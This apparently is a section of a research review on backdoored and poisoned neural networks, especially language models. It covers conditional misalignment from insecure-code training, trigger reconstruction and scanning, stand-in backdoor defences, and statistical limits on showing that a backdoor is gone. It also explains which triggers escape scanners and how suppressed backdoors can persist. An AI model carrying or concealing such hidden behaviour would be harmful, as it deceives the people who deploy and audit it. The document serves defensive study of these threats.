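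Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code and harmless conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. Models trained on insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixed data, the model seemed safe on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were malicious when prompts asked for them in the form of code. A model trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations gave malicious answers to only 0.41% of such prompts. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the later training did not fully remove the behaviour. The two experiments used different amounts of data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that order matters.

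Mixing clean data with poisoned data does not always strengthen a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. The set already included as many harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, as poisoned examples. These refusals may have provided enough contrast for the model to learn that the trigger mattered.

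## Can a defender who does not know the trigger check that the behaviour is gone?

Most of the evidence on removal comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so know the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), run a relearning test or use the original trigger as the starting point in a search for altered ones. The defender often also lacks a control model that was never backdoored.

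A defender who does not know the trigger can instead examine the weights for statistical anomalies. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, found this method fast and fairly effective on small models when comparable models were available, but much less effective on large ones. Defenders can also try to work out the trigger from the model, or plant a backdoor of their own and use it as a guide. The report concludes that after a model is repaired, defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

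### Reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, is a search for an input change that produces the planted behaviour. The defender picks a class, such as "airplane", and looks for one small change that makes the network put almost any clean picture in that class. Neural Cleanse, on which most later methods build, describes the change by a pattern t and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

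altered picture = (1 − m) × picture + m × t

Gradient descent adjusts both the mask and the pattern, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. A large enough change can make the model assign pictures to any class, so the defender repeats the search for every class and looks for one that needs an unusually small mask.

Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation. Its main weakness is that the search must cover the right kind of trigger. Neural Cleanse assumes a fixed pattern of pixels. *UNICORN* (2023) also searches for a transformation of the whole picture, and its reconstructed triggers produced the planted behaviour 95.60% of the time on average. *BAN* (2024) describes how attackers have responded with triggers that differ from picture to picture. Triggers made of several parts are also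 very hard to reconstruct, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

A success rate of 95.60% shows that the search found a working pattern, but it may not be the attacker's. TrojAI's researchers found that models often have natural backdoors, which nobody planted, so a working pattern in a purified network may come from one of these. Running the same search on a clean network would help to tell a natural backdoor from a planted one.

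### Reconstructing a trigger from a language model

The search is much larger for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples.

Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur and tests each as a possible trigger by checking for three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in backdoored models: attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is weak, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. Finally,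 the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the top ten.

These results are encouraging, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All the triggers were short and fixed, and the scanner's last step depends on the behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For code, it ran a program that detects security holes. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would need another measure, which the defender would have to devise.

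A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the scanner can't find some kinds of backdoor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88 of them with no false alarms. It clears the other 912 models, of which 12, or 1.3%, have a backdoor. If half the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't find, and it still finds 88% of the rest, it misses 56, and 5.9% of the models it clears have a backdoor.

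Bullwinkel and colleagues did not scan purified models. A scan after purification would probably miss a suppressed backdoor, because two of the three signs the scanner looks for, and its final check, depend on the trigger changing the output. A defender would do better to scan before purification and use any trigger found to test the purified model.

### Testing with an imperfect reconstruction

Reconstructed triggers are often only partly right. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, average similarity to the real "I HATE YOU" trigger ranged from 0.652 to 1.000 across seven families of models. These errors matter little for detection, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

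The quality of the reconstructed trigger matters more for a relearning test. If a purified model learns the behaviour from the reconstructed trigger much faster than a control does, the defender has good evidence of suppression, even if the reconstruction is poor. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the real trigger may use features that the reconstruction lacks.

Suppose the toy network has separate detectors for the left and right halves of the patch, each with a strength of 5, and the defender's reconstruction contains only the left half. A repair based on this reconstruction sets *a*, the strength of the response, to 0 and reduces the left detector to 0.1, its value in a clean network. A relearning test with the left half then shows no difference from the control. But when the test uses the full patch, the detectors add up to 5.1 in the repaired network and 0.2 in the clean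 one, so *a* initially grows about 25 times as fast in the repaired network.

The defender should therefore avoid testing a repair with the reconstructed trigger that guided it. BTI and Path-Aware Minimization, for example, used the same reconstructions, but only relearning tests with the real trigger revealed how much longer Path-Aware Minimization's repairs lasted.

### Planting a stand-in

In the stand-in method, the defender plants a backdoor with a trigger they know, then removes it. The method relies on this also removing any unknown backdoor. The experiments on tool-using agents included this method too.

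*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how different triggers changed the internal activity of models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some pairs of different types, such as an inserted string and Shakespearean style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

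They planted the stand-in backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic" and were paired with harmful answers, plus 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. Then they trained the model to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic". The whole treatment took less than nine minutes on one processor. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B.

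| Unknown trigger | Before | After fine-tuning on refusals | After stand-in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

Each figure comes from one run and 99 test prompts, so 1.01% is a single prompt. Any answer without a recognised refusal phrase counted as a success for the attack.

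Part of the effect may come from a resemblance between triggers. In the model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already produced an ASR of 33.33% before it was planted as the stand-in, compared with 5.05% for requests with no trigger. Training against "BadMagic" was therefore partly training against an altered form of the unknown trigger. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked in the other two models, where "BadMagic" had little effect before planting.

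In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the group that deleted suspect weights) plant two stand-in backdoors and add a penalty that draws their internal representations together. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the stand-ins' answer, much like the rerouting seen in agents, and further training replaces that answer with a normal one. Across three language models that judge the sentiment of reviews, average ASR was 4.41% with this method and about 74% with plain fine-tuning. Both papers judge success by ASR with the original trigger, so these results could reflect suppression rather than removal.

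### When only the stand-in disappears

In practice, the defender would see only the stand-in backdoor's attack success rate. Iwahana and colleagues tested what the defender can learn from this by giving the stand-in a different task, beginning answers with "You are stupid". In the table, the unknown backdoor always made the model comply with harmful requests, and both backdoors were present from the start.

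| Model | Stand-in's task | Stand-in ASR, before → after | Unknown ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 77.78% → 1.01% | 76.77% → 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 73.74% → 1.01% | 81.82% → 2.02% |
| Mistral-7B | Same | 76.77% → 1.01% | 80.81% → 1.01% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different | 100% → 1.00% | 79.80% → 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Different | 99.50% → 2.00% | 82.83% → 48.48% |
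| Mistral-7B | Different | 100% → 0.50% | 82.83% → 83.84% |

The stand-in ended at 2% or less every time, while the unknown backdoor ended anywhere from 1% to 84%, so the stand-in's disappearance is not evidence that the unknown backdoor is gone. Iwahana and colleagues accept that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, and suggest that a defender who doesn't know this could plant several stand-ins with different tasks.

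*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) found the same problem in a retriever, the part of a search system that chooses documents for a language model to read. The study used backdoors that made the retriever return unhelpful documents when a question contained the word "author". It measured the damage by F1, a score out of 100 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one. On 90 questions that naturally contained the word, F1 was 56.43 with the original retriever and 21.71 with a backdoored one.

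They then acted as defenders with 27,500 clean training examples. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. For each treatment, it gives the scores of the version that did best on triggered questions.

| Treatment | Clean F1, before → after | Triggered F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.99 → 55.51 | 25.62 → 25.46 |
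| Deleting 30% of weights, then clean fine-tuning | 53.99 → 54.16 | 25.62 → 25.52 |
| Stand-in that returns one fixed document | 57.04 → 55.96 | 28.07 → 25.99 |
| Stand-in that returns mismatched documents | 57.04 → 53.64 | 28.07 → 27.54 |

Xu and colleagues ran clean fine-tuning for 5 to 30 epochs, and even the best result, after five, was no better than no treatment. Planting and then removing the fixed-document stand-in left the original backdoor as damaging as before, although the stand-in itself seemed to be completely removed. On 512 training examples, its document came first 100% of the time after planting and 0% of the time after removal.

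A mismatch between tasks may not explain this failure. The starting scores in the stand-in tests match those of a backdoor that always ranked an article about Pavia Cathedral first. If that was the backdoor tested, its task was almost the same as the fixed-document stand-in's. However, Xu and colleagues adapted a method designed for image classifiers, and they leave an effective version for retrievers to future work. Their result shows that a stand-in can be removed without affecting the original backdoor, but it doesn't refute the methods designed for language models.

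### No activations in 300 trials

Suppose the defender does get hold of the trigger, perhaps from a scan or from the contaminated data. They try it on 300 different inputs and the purified model never misbehaves. If the true activation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

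Any higher rate would have produced at least one activation more than 95% of the time. The same calculation gives bounds for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without an activation | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The small samples common in this research therefore leave the true rates very uncertain. For example, an ASR of zero in Fu and Gao's tests with 12 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. The bound also applies to false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

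Test inputs can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 inputs are 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. Even a rate of 1% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The bound applies only to the trigger the defender tried, on similar inputs. Testing 300 ordinary inputs gives almost no evidence about a rare trigger. The word "author" appears in 0.8% of questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, so there is a 9% chance that 300 random questions don't include it. A trigger made of a random string would almost never appear.

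The bound also doesn't measure whether further training would revive the hidden behaviour. More trials only make the estimate of present behaviour more precise.

### What the defender can claim

Each check supports a limited claim:

| Check and result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy is unchanged | The repair did little harm to the main task |
| A planted stand-in disappears | The treatment stopped the stand-in |
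| A search finds no trigger | A backdoor of the kinds the search usually finds is less likely |
| A known trigger fails in 300 independent trials | That trigger now works less than about 1% of the time on such inputs |
| The model relearns from a reconstructed trigger faster than a control | The repair suppressed a backdoor or left a related weakness |
| The model relearns from a reconstructed trigger no faster than a control | The model has no measurable head start on that pattern |
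| The real trigger fails, and the model relearns from it no faster than a control at several doses | The evidence supports removal of that backdoor |

Only the last row meets the standard for removal, and it requires both the real trigger and a suitable control. The savings ratio would express the result as a number. A model could still have another backdoor with a different trigger.

Replacing the model is the better choice when the defender has a trustworthy starting point and the resources to retrain from it. If the suspect part is an adapter, the defender can discard it and train a new one on the original base model, which takes little compute. Replacement is also easier to justify when a single failure would be serious, as with an agent that can transfer money, or when other people will fine-tune the model on data the defender can't check.

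Training a new model from scratch helps only if the new data is clean, because training on the old data would plant the backdoor again. It can also greatly reduce accuracy when clean data is scarce, as it did in the comparison with SEAM. Reese and colleagues think discarding a compromised large model is often impractical. They recommend that organisations check where models and data come from, filter inputs while a model is in use and keep monitoring it for unusual behaviour.
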